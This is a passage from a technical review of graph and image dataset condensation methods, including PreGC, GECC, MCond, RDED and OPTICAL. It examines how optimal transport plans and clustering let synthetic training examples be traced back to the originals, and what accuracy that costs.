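If γ is 0.2 in the three-paper example, the graph plan matches by position. With τ = 0.5, the representation plan also matches by position, and the loss is zero. With τ = 0.1, the two plans match a and b differently. Four entries differ by 1/3 each, which makes the loss 2/3. Giving p a feature of 0 and q a feature of 1 would remove this difference, since the synthetic graph would then be a copy of the original.

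The full objective adds this plan-matching loss, multiplied by a weight, to the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of representations. The Wasserstein term pulls the synthetic representations towards the original ones, while the plan-matching loss favours a synthetic graph in which nodes keep the same partners before and after diffusion. Exact plans change in jumps, as they do here between τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, so they would give an optimiser little gradient to use. Sinkhorn iterations avoid this problem because their plans change smoothly.

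If the transport plans computed before and after diffusion agree, the correspondence depends less on which one is used. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, though, because the optimiser changes the synthetic graph until the plans agree.

After condensation, PreGC keeps the representation plan for the finished synthetic nodes.

### Carrying labels across

PreGC next rounds each original node's row of the representation plan, assigning the node entirely to the synthetic node with the largest entry. The result is an assignment matrix, $\hat P$, with a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere. An original node with 51% of its mass on one synthetic node and 49% on another now belongs entirely to the first.

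Rounding a transport plan doesn't necessarily correct its errors. In the six-number example from the previous section, the regularised plan with ε = 10 sent 73% of original 3 to the distant synthetic example 12.5, so rounding would assign all of it there. The plan with ε = 100 was far more blurred, but it sent 60% of original 3 to 1.5, so rounding would assign it correctly.

Labels then pass through the assignment matrix. Each synthetic node receives the average label of the labelled originals assigned to it:

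$$\tilde y_j=\frac{\sum_{i\in\Omega}\hat P_{ij}\,y_i}{\sum_{i\in\Omega}\hat P_{ij}},$$

where Ω is the set of labelled originals. If 30 labelled papers on machine learning and ten on computer vision belong to one synthetic node, its label is 75% machine learning and 25% computer vision. For prices instead of categories, the label is the average price. The formula has no answer for a synthetic node that receives no labelled originals, so such nodes need a separate rule.

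Yan and colleagues call this step a "traceable semantic harmonizer". With it, new labels don't require a new condensed graph. They tested this on OGB-Arxiv, a large citation network, by changing the share of originals with labels while keeping the synthetic features and edges fixed. As the number of labels grew, accuracy on the condensed graph followed a similar pattern to accuracy on the original graph.

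Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that condensing a graph and training on the result should take no more computation than training on the original. A condensed graph that accepts new labels can be reused, so the computation spent on condensing it can be recovered over several tasks instead of just one.

### Results across tasks

Yan and colleagues compared PreGC with six other condensation methods on five graphs. For each method, they trained a graph neural network on the condensed graph and tested it on held-out nodes of the original graph. Their default network was SGC, which averages features over neighbours and then applies a linear classifier.

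PreGC condensed Pubmed, a network of medical papers, from 19,717 nodes to about 30, or 0.15% of the original. Training on the condensed graph gave 81.0% accuracy at classifying papers, compared with 78.8% for training on the whole graph and 78.6% for the best rival method, SGDD. Nine different graph neural networks each did better when trained on the same condensed graph than on the whole graph, averaging 79.8% against 78.1%.

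The usual Pubmed setup has only 60 labelled training papers, so a condensed graph can beat the 78.8% reached with the whole graph. Condensation also uses the features and links of thousands of unlabelled papers. A label on a synthetic node can stand for a group of similar papers, which may help when labels are this scarce. Gupta and colleagues warn that a ratio of node counts leaves out edges and the length of the feature lists, so 0.15% doesn't fully measure how much smaller the condensed graph is.

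The loss is clearer on other tasks. In link prediction, which means predicting which nodes are joined, PreGC scored 86.3% on Pubmed, compared with 95.0% for the whole graph. These scores are AUC, the chance that the network ranks a real link above a false one. On Cora, a smaller citation network, five of the six rival methods clustered papers better than PreGC when the condensed graph had 1.3% of the nodes.

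Moving a condensed graph between tasks is a more relevant test for tracing. OGB-Arxiv has labels for both topic and publication year. The column headings below give the task used for condensation, followed by the task used for testing, and the figures are percentages of correct predictions:

| Training data | Topic → topic | Year → topic | Year → year | Topic → year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | 64.4 | 64.4 | 55.4 | 55.4 |
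| PreGC | 60.6 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 51.5 |
| CGC | 58.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| GCond | 56.7 | 41.4 | 49.3 | 42.5 |
| SGDD | 58.7 | 27.8 | 41.7 | 42.3 |

The condensed graphs have about 2,100 nodes, 1.25% of the original number. PreGC loses about one point of accuracy when it moves from the year task to the topic task, while CGC, the best competing method on that transfer, loses more than five. SGDD also uses optimal transport, but its accuracy falls by half, so using optimal transport isn't enough to make a condensed graph reusable.

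The comparison favours PreGC in one respect, because its six rivals have no transport plan for passing new labels to their synthetic nodes. Their scores on the second task therefore depend on how those nodes get labels. The comparison also omits some methods built for transfer. *ST-GCond* (Yang, 2025) reports gains of 2.5% to 18.7% over existing methods when the task or dataset changes. *Data-Centric Graph Condensation via Diffusion Matching* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) condenses graphs without tying them to a task or a model, and *PLGC* (2026) replaces missing labels with pseudo-labels it generates itself.

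PreGC can condense a graph for a numerical target such as price, unlike rival methods, which need categories to start condensing. But on H&M, a graph of a clothing retailer's products, predictions based on PreGC's condensed graph explained only 34% of the variation in prices, compared with 51% for the whole graph.

### What label transfer reveals about the plan

Label transfer is the strongest practical evidence that PreGC's plan contains real information. PreGC doesn't use topic labels to make the synthetic features and edges, so the topics reach the synthetic nodes only through the assignment matrix. OGB-Arxiv has about 91,000 labelled training papers in 40 topics, or about 43 papers for each synthetic node. A random matrix would give most synthetic nodes a similar mix of topics, unrelated to their features, and a classifier trained on them could hardly reach 59.6%.

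A comparison of class averages supports the same conclusion. Yan and colleagues averaged the features of each class in the original and condensed graphs, before diffusion and after one to five rounds of it. The two graphs' averages differed less with PreGC than with two competing methods, CGC and GDEM, even though PreGC received its labels only after condensation.

However, this evidence is about groups of originals rather than individual ones. If two labelled machine learning papers belong to different synthetic nodes, swapping their assignments leaves every synthetic label unchanged, so topic accuracy can't show which assignment is right. Success with publication years narrows the possibilities a little, because an undetected swap must then involve two papers with the same topic and year, but there are still a great many such pairs among 91,000 papers. Unlabelled papers don't enter the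 formula, so label transfer provides no direct check on their assignments.

It is also unclear how much of the success depends on this particular plan. To test this, one could assign each original node to the synthetic node with the nearest representation after condensation, then transfer labels using these assignments. If accuracy stayed the same, label transfer would show that the synthetic nodes resemble groups of originals with similar labels, and the transport plan would be only one of several ways to find those groups.

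The ablation study on H&M doesn't settle this either, because neither of its changes isolates the plan-matching loss. Removing the random diffusion steps lowered category accuracy from 69.1% to 66.6%. Fixing the synthetic labels before condensation, as earlier methods do, lowered category accuracy to 67.5% and reduced price prediction more, from 34.4% to 29.1%.

PreGC has an optional fine-tuning stage that improves the labels for a particular task. At intervals during training, it computes another transport plan between the network's predictions for the original nodes and those for the synthetic nodes, then mixes this plan into the assignment matrix. On OGB-Arxiv, fine-tuning raised the year-to-topic result from 59.6% to 60.9%. But the new matrix partly reflects one network's predictions for one task, so anyone interested in provenance should keep the matrix from before fine-tuning.

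### The node significance score

Yan and colleagues also use the representation plan to rank the original nodes. In each column of the plan, they keep the H largest entries and set the rest to zero. The significance score of an original is the sum of what remains in its row:

$$s_i=\sum_{j:\,i\in \mathrm{top}_H(j)}P^Z_{ij},$$

where $\mathrm{top}_H(j)$ is the set of originals with the H largest entries in column j. They say the score reveals how much different originals contribute to the condensed graph.

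Without the mask that removes the smaller entries, the score would usually be useless. In a plan with uniform marginals, every original has the same mass, so

$$\sum_jP^Z_{ij}=\frac1N\qquad\text{for every original } i.$$

The ranking comes entirely from the mask, because without it every original node would have the same score, whatever it contributed. Even with the mask, no original node can score more than 1/N, so one that shaped twenty synthetic nodes can't outrank one that shaped a single synthetic node and kept its full mass.

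The regularised plan for the six numbers shows what the mask rewards. With ε = 10, the scores are as follows, given as a percentage of each original's mass:

| Original | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 3 | H = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 77 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 73 | 100 |
| 12 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 13 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With H = 1, the most significant originals are 0 and 13, the two extremes. Originals 1 and 2 are both closer to the synthetic example at 1.5 than original 0 is, but they send more of their mass to 12.5. The score favours originals that clearly belong to one synthetic example over another, which isn't the same as favouring those most like it. (These figures use squared distances. With plain distances, as in PreGC, 0 and 1 would tie.)

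The problem with an exact plan would instead be ties, because it splits so few originals between synthetic nodes. If it matched Cora's 2,708 papers to 70 synthetic nodes, it would assign at least 2,639 papers entirely to one node each, and those papers would tie for the largest possible entry. Each column would contain dozens of tied papers, so the choice of the top two would depend on how the software breaks ties.

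Unbalanced transport relaxes the row totals, so it would let the unmasked sums differ, but an original with a good match isn't necessarily important.

### Choosing training nodes on Cora

Yan and colleagues tested the significance score by using it to choose a new training set for Cora. The default set has 140 labelled papers, 20 from each of seven classes. They selected the same number by score and trained SGC on the original graph with those labels. Compared with the default set, the new set gave higher accuracy and made training more efficient.

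Yan and colleagues also found that the selected papers were more spread out than those in the default set. After two rounds of diffusion, the average distance from each training paper to its nearest neighbour in the training set was larger. They present this as support for the score, but it also suggests a simpler explanation for the gain in accuracy. Su (2024) finds in *Comprehensive Overview of GNN Experiments* that graph neural networks predict better for nodes close to the training set. A well-spread set leaves fewer nodes far from a labelled one, so it could improve accuracy even if its members contributed little to the condensed graph.

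The score automatically produces some spread because it takes nodes from every column. For example, choosing two papers from each of 70 columns would give 140 papers from across the network. Choosing two from each of 70 k-means clusters would give a similar spread without a condensed graph.

This makes the default set a weak comparison. K-Center, a standard selection method, picks nodes so that no other node is too far from a selected one. If K-Center matched the significance score on Cora, good coverage could explain the whole gain. Comparing the score with many random sets of 140 papers would show whether the default set was unusually poor. Without these comparisons, the experiment shows that the score can find useful papers to label, which is useful when labels are expensive, but it doesn't show whether the transport plan is the reason.

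The condensed graph also isn't used after the papers have been chosen, since SGC trains on the original graph. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the papers' contributions to the condensed graph, which the score is supposed to measure. A more direct test would be to delete the highest-scoring papers, condense the graph again, and compare the change in accuracy with the change after deleting the same number of papers at random.

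## Clustering, learned mappings and selection

PreGC's transport plan only partly determines the synthetic nodes, because an optimiser still sets their features. GECC, the method in *Scalable Graph Condensation with Evolving Capabilities* (Gong, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), uses no optimiser. It mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours, clusters the results, and uses each cluster's average as a synthetic node. Anyone with the mixed features and the cluster memberships can recompute every synthetic node exactly.

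### Synthetic nodes as cluster averages

The mixing step is

$$Z=\alpha_0X+\alpha_1\hat AX+\alpha_2\hat A^2X .$$

X holds the raw features, one node per row. Multiplying by $\hat A$ replaces each node's features with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' features, and multiplying twice also includes the neighbours' neighbours. Gong and colleagues choose the three weights by trying values between −0.3 and 0.9 and checking accuracy on validation nodes.

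GECC then clusters the labelled training nodes of each class separately, so every synthetic node has a definite label. The assignment matrix P has a row for each labelled node and a column for each cluster. In hard clustering, each row contains a single 1. In soft clustering, a node between two clusters might have entries of 0.8 and 0.2, and each row adds up to 1. Gong and colleagues use soft clustering on small graphs and the faster hard version on large ones. Either way, synthetic node j is

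$$s_j=\frac{\sum_iP_{ij}z_i}{\sum_iP_{ij}},$$

where $z_i$ is row i of Z. This is the weighted mean that defines a generating plan. The condensed graph has no edges, since the mixed features already contain information about the neighbours.

### The case for equal clusters

Gong and colleagues want clusters that are compact and also similar in size. With $n_j$ for the size of cluster j and $u_j$ for the size it would have if its class were divided equally, their objective is

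$$J=\lVert Z-PS\rVert^2+\sum_j(n_j-u_j)^2 ,$$

where S holds the synthetic nodes.

Like the penalty in unbalanced transport, the size penalty is soft, so cluster sizes can differ when the data are lopsided. In the six-number example, the natural clusters of four and two have a total squared error of 5.5 and a size penalty of 2. Moving original 3 in with 12 and 13 makes the sizes equal but raises the total squared error to 62.7, so original 3 stays in the cluster of four.

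The argument for balance comes from a theorem about linear models. If W holds the weights a model learns from the original graph and W′ those it learns from the condensed one, then

$$\lVert W-W'\rVert\le c\,\big(\max_jn_j\big)^2 ,$$

where c depends only on the original data. For a given number of clusters, the bound is lowest when they are all the same size.

This is weak support in practice. GECC condenses the 153,932 training posts in Reddit, a graph of posts from the discussion site, to about 155 nodes. Even perfectly equal clusters would contain about 1,000 posts each, making the bound about a million times c. The proof also assumes that the centroids determine a unique set of weights, which requires at least as many centroids as features. Reddit has 602 features per post, so the assumption fails there.

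A simpler reason to balance cluster sizes is that training normally counts every synthetic node equally, so a post in a cluster of 10 has 100 times the weight of one in a cluster of 1,000.

The balance term only affects which finished clustering GECC keeps. GECC runs an ordinary clustering algorithm up to 50 times and keeps the run with the lowest J. On Citeseer, a small citation network, choosing among repeated runs raised average accuracy from 63.8% to 65.5%, though the gain could be due to tighter clusters as much as to more equal ones. On large graphs, GECC runs the algorithm only once, so the term has no effect.

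### Content that the assignment matrix misses

A row of the assignment matrix shows which synthetic node an original belongs to, but the synthetic node averages mixed features, and these include content from other originals. Take the three linked papers a–b–c again, with features 0, 1 and 10. Averaging each paper with its neighbours twice gives paper a the value

$$\tfrac{5}{12}\cdot0+\tfrac{5}{12}\cdot1+\tfrac16\cdot10\approx2.08 .$$

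If a is alone in its cluster, the matrix traces the synthetic node entirely to a. But a's own feature adds nothing to the 2.08. Paper c supplies 80% of it, even though c has no link to a and could belong to a different class.

Many original examples have no row in the matrix. On Cora, the matrix covers only the 140 labelled training papers and leaves out the other 2,568. An omitted paper's words still enter the synthetic nodes if that paper is within two links of a labelled one.

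A fuller record is possible because every step after choosing the clusters is linear. In matrix form,

$$S=D^{-1}P^{\top}\big(\alpha_0I+\alpha_1\hat A+\alpha_2\hat A^2\big)X ,$$

where D is a diagonal matrix of cluster sizes. Everything to the left of X is a table of how much of each original's raw features goes into each synthetic node, including the originals with no row in P. Gong and colleagues don't compute this table, but it needs only quantities that GECC already has.

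Its entries wouldn't always be shares, because the mixing weights can be negative. On Pubmed the weights are −0.2 for a paper's own features, 0.3 for one step and 0.9 for two. If a paper has nine neighbours that each have nine neighbours, its own features get a total weight of −0.2 + 0.03 + 0.09 = −0.08. The paper's own words are therefore subtracted from its representation, so it is hard to describe them as contributing a percentage.

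Clustering the raw features would avoid all this, and on some graphs accuracy drops only slightly, from 91.4% to 90.4% on Reddit and from 66.7% to 63.6% on Ogbn-arxiv, where the best weights use just one step of neighbours. On Cora, however, it drops from 83.0% to 19.2%.

### Accuracy, speed and the evidence for traceability

Keeping a record doesn't make GECC less accurate than its rivals on Reddit. The times below are averages over five stages of a growing graph, and the accuracies are for the full-sized graph:

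| Training data | Accuracy (%) | Condensation time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | 93.7 | – |
| GECC | 91.4 | 4.9 |
| GEOM | 91.3 | 1,816 |
| GCDM | 90.0 | 337 |
| GCond | 89.8 | 6,130 |
| Best selection of real nodes | 59.3 | 24 |

GEOM matches training trajectories, and GCDM matches distributions. (The main results table in Gong and colleagues' paper appears to swap the headings for GCond and GCDM. The figures here follow the appendix, which also fits their claim that GECC is over 1,000 times faster than GCond.)

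On Ogbn-arxiv, GEOM reaches 69.6% accuracy and GECC reaches 66.7%. GEOM has no table linking its synthetic nodes to the originals, so a user who needs one and chooses GECC instead loses about three points of accuracy on this graph.

GECC is also fast enough to save time on a single training run. Condensing Reddit and training on the result takes about six seconds, compared with an average of 11.5 seconds for training on the whole graph. That meets the standard Gupta and colleagues proposed for condensation, at least in running time. But the 4.9 seconds can't include the search for good mixing weights, and the clustering ran on different hardware from the network training.

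When new nodes arrive, GECC starts from the old centroids and adds new ones in regions the old ones cover badly. On Reddit, this cut the number of clustering iterations at the last stage by about 90%. Old posts can move to other clusters, so a trace is valid only for one version of the condensed graph.

Gong and colleagues present traceability as one of GECC's main advantages but don't test it in the main text. Their appendix includes a t-SNE plot, which shows high-dimensional data in two dimensions while trying to keep similar points together. The synthetic nodes appear among the originals of their own class, with few outliers. This is almost guaranteed, because each synthetic node is an average of nodes from that class. Gong and colleagues don't change or remove the originals in a cluster to see how that affects a trained model.

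The trace is also much more specific on some graphs than others. On Cora, each synthetic node is an average of about two labelled papers, which a person could read. On Reddit, each is an average of about 1,000 posts, all weighted equally.

Before GECC, *Rethinking and Accelerating Graph Condensation* (2024) introduced CGC, which also condenses a graph by dividing up its classes. It turns the matching of class distributions into a problem of partitioning each class, then calculates the synthetic features with a formula. According to Gong and colleagues, CGC learns how much weight to give each node before merging a group. A record of a merger would therefore need the learned weights as well as the list of members. Gong and colleagues left CGC out of their comparison because its code wasn't available.

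### MCond's mapping for new nodes

MCond, the exception in Hashemi and colleagues' survey, needs its mapping to handle new nodes. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Condensation for Inductive Node Representation Learning*, noticed that a condensed graph speeds up training but not later use. To classify a new Reddit post, the network needs the features of the post's neighbours, which are in the original graph. That graph therefore has to stay in storage, and every prediction has to use it.

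MCond learns a matrix Q that approximates each original node's representation as a weighted mixture of synthetic ones:

$$h_i\approx\sum_jQ_{ij}\tilde h_j .$$

The same weights redirect a new node's links from original nodes to synthetic ones. Suppose a new post is linked to two original posts, whose rows in Q are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8). Adding the rows gives the new post a link of strength 0.9 to the first synthetic node and 1.1 to the second. The network can then classify the post using only the small graph.

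MCond alternates between training the synthetic graph and training the mapping Q. With Q fixed, it adjusts the synthetic nodes using gradient matching and a loss that measures how well they predict the original edges through Q. With the synthetic graph fixed, it adjusts Q to reconstruct the original nodes and to give newly attached nodes the same representations they would have in the full graph. Finally, it sets small entries of Q to zero to save memory.

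On Reddit, this made predictions up to 121.5 times faster. A network trained on the original graph scored 94.0% when it used that graph for predictions and 91.5% with a synthetic graph 0.1% of the size.

Gong and colleagues credit MCond with improving traceability, but Q expresses originals in terms of synthetic nodes, and provenance requires the reverse. In the six-number example, a mixture of 86% of 1.5 and 14% of 12.5 reconstructs original 3 almost perfectly. This links 3 to 12.5 because the 14% weight brings the total close to 3, even if 12.5 was made by averaging only 12 and 13.

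The task of placing new nodes also shapes Q. When Gao and colleagues removed the loss for newly attached nodes, accuracy on Reddit fell from 88.8% to 82.6% (with the network also trained on the synthetic graph). Q partly steers the synthetic nodes through the edge loss, but gradient matching also shapes them without using Q, and Q can't reproduce the nodes.

*EXGC* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses "explainable" in another sense, for a condensation method that finds the synthetic nodes most informative for training but doesn't trace them to the original examples.

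### Selected examples and stitched crops

Provenance is simplest when the small training set consists of real examples. Each column of the correspondence plan then has one positive entry, and the rows for unselected originals contain only zeros. The correspondence doesn't need to be estimated, and anyone can inspect the original behind each entry.

This simplicity comes with much worse results on Reddit, where the best selection of real nodes reached only 59.3%. Centroids of raw features reached 90.4% with the same number of nodes. They contain no neighbour information either, so losing neighbours isn't the main reason selection does worse. Most of the centroids' advantage seems to come from averaging about 1,000 posts instead of keeping one.

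Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Diversity and Realism of Distilled Dataset*, pack images more tightly without averaging them, by building synthetic images from pieces of real photographs. For each of the 1,000 classes of photographs in ImageNet-1K, their method, RDED, picks 300 photographs at random and cuts several crops from each. A classifier trained on the full dataset scores the crops, and RDED keeps the crop from each photograph that is easiest for the classifier to label correctly. It then takes the best 40 of these crops and joins them in fours to make ten images.

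Each synthetic image therefore combines equal parts of four known photographs, and its maker could record which photograph supplied each pixel. A classifier trained on these images reached 42.0% accuracy, compared with 21.3% for SRe2L, an optimisation-based method. RDED took seven minutes to make the images, while SRe2L took six hours.

The labels can't be traced as exactly. RDED uses soft labels, which give a probability for every class rather than a single class. They come from a teacher network trained on the full dataset, so all the original photographs influenced them. *Label-Augmented Dataset Distillation* (2024) objects that RDED repeatedly uses the teacher to label new variations of the images during training. This gives the new classifier a practically unlimited supply of information from the teacher that isn't in the ten images per class.

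Even the record of which photographs the pixels came from is easy to lose. *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* (2025) describes DELT, a successor to RDED that starts from RDED's images and optimises some of them. The pixels in an optimised image then no longer come entirely from its four source photographs.

### What exact provenance costs in accuracy

If distilled images were much better for training than selected photographs, exact provenance would be expensive. In June 2026, Mittal, Mehra and Kimball (2026), in *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification*, found no such advantage on ImageNet-1K. They compared seven recent distillation methods with four ways of selecting photographs, using the same training procedure for all of them. These are the accuracies, in percent, for a standard network called ResNet-18:

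| Images per class | Labels | Best distilled | Best selected | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Class only | 15.6 | 18.9 | 9.3 |
| 50 | Class only | 39.3 | 43.5 | 39.2 |
| 10 | From one teacher | 46.0 | 46.9 | 44.6 |
| 50 | From one teacher | 60.4 | 61.0 | 60.6 |

The class-only results matter most for provenance, because a teacher's labels bring in information from the whole dataset. Those labels also hide most of the differences between image sets. With ten images per class, they raise accuracy for random photographs from 9.3% to 44.6%. This is above the 42.0% Sun and colleagues reported for RDED, so the labels may explain much of RDED's success.

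The best selection method with class-only labels, AUM, trains a classifier on the full dataset and measures how confidently the classifier labels each photograph during training. Mittal and colleagues discard the hardest photographs, then sample evenly across the remaining range of difficulty. This took six hours for either ten or 50 images per class. ManifoldGD, the best distillation method with class-only labels, took 12.8 hours for ten images per class and 51.7 hours for 50, excluding the time to train its image generator.

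AUM's lead at ten images per class depends on how many hard photographs it discards. In a separate test of this setting, accuracy was 18.4% when AUM discarded 90% but 15.1% when it discarded half, slightly below ManifoldGD. Mittal and colleagues chose the setting by comparing results under the same class-only procedure, which may have favoured selection. The lead at 50 images per class is more secure, since all five settings they tried beat every distillation method.

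Distillation beat selection in some cases. On ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, the best distilled set scored 60.0% with ten images per class and class-only labels, against 57.8% for the best selected set. With 50 images per class, selection led by 81.7% to 77.2%. Distillation also led on ImageNet-1K with five images per class and a teacher's labels, by 34.2% to 32.1%.

We can know the exact source of a selected photograph without knowing why it was chosen. AUM's classifier trains on every photograph, so a rejected photograph can affect which others are selected.

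The comparison covers only image classification, and six of the seven distillation methods use image generators. None uses gradient or trajectory matching, which are hard to run on datasets this large but work well on small images. On CIFAR-10, with ten images per class, trajectory matching reached 65.3% accuracy. Sun and colleagues got 50.2% with RDED, which at this image size takes each synthetic image from a single photograph. In that setting, keeping exact provenance for the pixels lowers accuracy by about 15 points, even when a teacher helps with the labels.

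## Correspondence in image and text distillation

Most image distillation methods adjust pixels with an optimiser, so they lack the exact records that selection and clustering provide. *OPTICAL* (Cui, Qin and colleagues, 2025) added a transport plan to several of these methods to make the synthetic images better for training. The plan also assigns each original a different share in each synthetic image. The work was motivated by a problem with matching averages, which also explains why the usual methods leave so little to trace.

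### Equal contributions from every original

As shown earlier, the distribution matching method of Zhao and Bilen, known as DM, uses the originals of a class only through their average. Writing its loss in terms of features gives each original's share. Let $x_i$ and $f_j$ be the features of the N originals and M synthetic images, with averages $\bar x$ and $\bar f$. The loss is $D=\lVert\bar f-\bar x\rVert^2$, so

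$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial f_j}=\frac{2}{M}\big(\bar f-\bar x\big)=\frac{2}{M}\bar f-\frac{2}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i .$$

The right-hand side does not depend on j, so all the synthetic images of the class get the same gradient in feature space. Each original has the same coefficient, 2/(NM), in every image's gradient, although the pixel changes can still differ between images.

Suppose the originals are the six numbers from earlier, 0, 1, 2, 3, 12 and 13, and the two synthetic examples start as copies of 2 and 3. The originals have a mean of 5.17 and the synthetic examples a mean of 2.5, so both synthetic examples move up by 2.67, to 4.67 and 5.67. Neither ends up near any original. If the originals were 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6, which have the same mean, the synthetic examples would end in the same places.

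*Improved Distribution Matching for Dataset Condensation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports something similar in real images. The average features of the original and synthetic sets matched, but the synthetic features were scattered and different classes were mixed together.

A correspondence plan for mean matching would therefore have the same number in every entry. It would be accurate, but it couldn't rank the originals. Originals with equal coefficients can still differ in influence. Removing 13 from the six originals lowers their mean to 3.6, while removing 3 raises it to 5.6, so 13 affects the synthetic examples' final positions much more.

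This result doesn't extend to every kind of distribution matching. *M3D* (2023) matches higher-order properties of the features, such as their spread, as well as their averages. It does this with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two feature lists are. With a Gaussian kernel of width σ, the pull of original i on synthetic image j is proportional to

$$e^{-\lVert x_i-f_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\,(x_i-f_j),$$

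so two originals can pull on the same image with different weights. Cui and colleagues still count M3D among the methods with equal contributions. That is true in the abstract space the kernel defines, where M3D also compares averages, but it isn't true of the features themselves.

### OPTICAL's contribution matrix

OPTICAL replaces the equal coefficients with a matrix of weights. The synthetic images start as randomly chosen originals, and each update then works as follows:

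1. Draw a batch of originals and compute features for them and for the synthetic images. (For gradient matching, use gradients instead of features.)
2. Measure the similarity $R_{ij}$ of each pair by averaging three Gaussian kernels of different widths. Identical features score 1, and very different ones score close to 0.
3. Set the cost of each match to $C_{ij}=1-R_{ij}$.
4. Start from $e^{-C_{ij}/\lambda}$ and run 20 Sinkhorn iterations, so that each row adds up to M and each column to the number of originals in the batch. The result is the contribution matrix P.
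5. Use P to weight the pairs in the loss, and adjust the pixels.

The entries of P average 1. Dividing them all by NM would give a transport plan with a total mass of 1 and equal marginals, like those in earlier sections. For DM, the weighted loss is

$$D_P=\lVert\bar f\rVert^2-\frac{2}{NM}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,x_i\cdot f_j ,\qquad \frac{\partial D_P}{\partial f_j}=\frac{2}{M}\big(\bar f-m_j\big),$$

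where $m_j=\frac1N\sum_iP_{ij}x_i$ is the weighted mean of column j. If every entry of P is 1, then every $m_j$ equals $\bar x$ and the method is ordinary mean matching.

The columns are harder to interpret because the gradient compares $m_j$ with the average of all the synthetic images rather than with image j. In the six-number example, exact transport with equal totals gives column means of 1 and 9.33. If the synthetic examples were already at 1 and 9.33, their average would be 5.17, and the loss would still push the first one down and the second one up. A column of P therefore describes the direction in which the originals pull an image, and the finished image may be far from the weighted mean of its column. The push eventually weakens because features that are far from all the originals have similarities close to zero, which makes the entries of P nearly equal again.

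### A diffuse matrix and small gains

In OPTICAL, even a synthetic image that perfectly matches an original gets only a modest share of that original's mass. The costs lie between 0 and 1, and Cui and colleagues chose 1/λ from values between 1.0 and 1.3, so the starting entries can differ by a factor of at most $e^{1.3}$, or about 3.7. Suppose a class has ten synthetic images, and each original is identical to one of them and completely unlike the other nine. At 1/λ = 1.3, 29% of an original's mass would go to the identical image and about 8% to each of the others. With 50 synthetic images, the identical one would get only 7%.

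These weights improved accuracy in nearly every setting, usually by about a point or less. The table gives some of the results, in percent. DREAM matches gradients, and the other methods match distributions:

| Method | Dataset | Images per class | Without OPTICAL | With OPTICAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 48.9 | 50.2 |
| DREAM | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 69.4 | 69.7 |
| M3D | CIFAR-100 | 50 | 50.9 | 53.0 |
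| IDM | CIFAR-100 | 1 | 20.1 | 24.4 |

The largest of these gains, with one synthetic image per class, is possible because IDM, the method of Zhao, Li and colleagues, cuts each stored image into a grid and enlarges every piece to full size. A two-by-two grid turns one stored image into four training images, so the matrix has four columns and OPTICAL can give them different weights. Without the grid, the matrix would have a single column. Since each row must add up to 1, every entry would be 1 and OPTICAL would change nothing. The matrix could also be used to trace each piece of a stored image separately.

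DM doesn't split its images into smaller ones, yet Cui and colleagues also report a gain for it with one image per class, from 3.9% to 4.7% on TinyImageNet. If they calculated the matrix separately for each class, the weights can't explain that gain.

The extra computation takes about 0.03 seconds per update. This is a large increase for DM on CIFAR-10, from 0.065 to 0.095 seconds, but only about 3% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

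Higher accuracy is weak evidence that the matrix matches each synthetic image to the right originals. On CIFAR-100, changing 1/λ from 1.0 to 1.5 made the matrix noticeably sharper, but accuracy stayed between 52.6% and 53.0%. The choice of similarity measure mattered more. On CIFAR-10, a linear kernel gave 47.8%, which is worse than DM without transport, while the three Gaussian kernels gave 50.2%. A stricter test would shuffle the rows of each matrix before using it. If accuracy stayed just as high, the benefit would come from treating the synthetic images differently, not from matching each one to suitable originals.

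### Three records that OPTICAL could leave

OPTICAL calculates a new matrix for every batch and uses it only to update the images. To trace the images back to the original examples, someone would have to keep the last matrix, add up all of them, or calculate a new one when the images are finished.

The last matrix is the easiest to save but the least useful. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 originals, and Cui and colleagues timed their method with batches of 128, so at least 4,872 originals would have no row at that batch size. The features would also come from the network used in the last update, and DM uses a new random network for each update.

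A running total would cover every original ever drawn. It would also take little storage, since a class with 5,000 originals and ten synthetic images needs only 50,000 numbers. As noted earlier, later updates may undo earlier ones. Working in batches introduces a separate error, even if the images never change.

The six numbers show how this error arises. Keep the synthetic examples fixed at 1.5 and 12.5, with equal totals. Draw a batch of originals, solve the transport problem exactly, and average the results over all possible batches. This table gives the percentage of each original that goes to 1.5:

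| Original | Batches of 1 | Batches of 2 | Batches of 4 | All 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 100 |
| 3 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 12 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With batches of one, each original has to be split equally, so the average contains no information. With batches of two, original 12 sends a fifth of its mass to 1.5, although it is only 0.5 away from 12.5. This happens whenever 12 is batched with 13, because the equal totals force one of them to go to 1.5. Larger batches bring the average closer to the plan for the whole set, but in this example even that plan puts original 3 in the wrong place.

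*Minibatch optimal transport distances; analysis and applications* (2021) defines this kind of averaged matrix and finds that it isn't the optimal plan for the full problem. In *Improving Mini-batch Optimal Transport via Partial Transportation*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) call the errors "misspecified mappings" and reduce them by leaving some mass in each batch unmatched.

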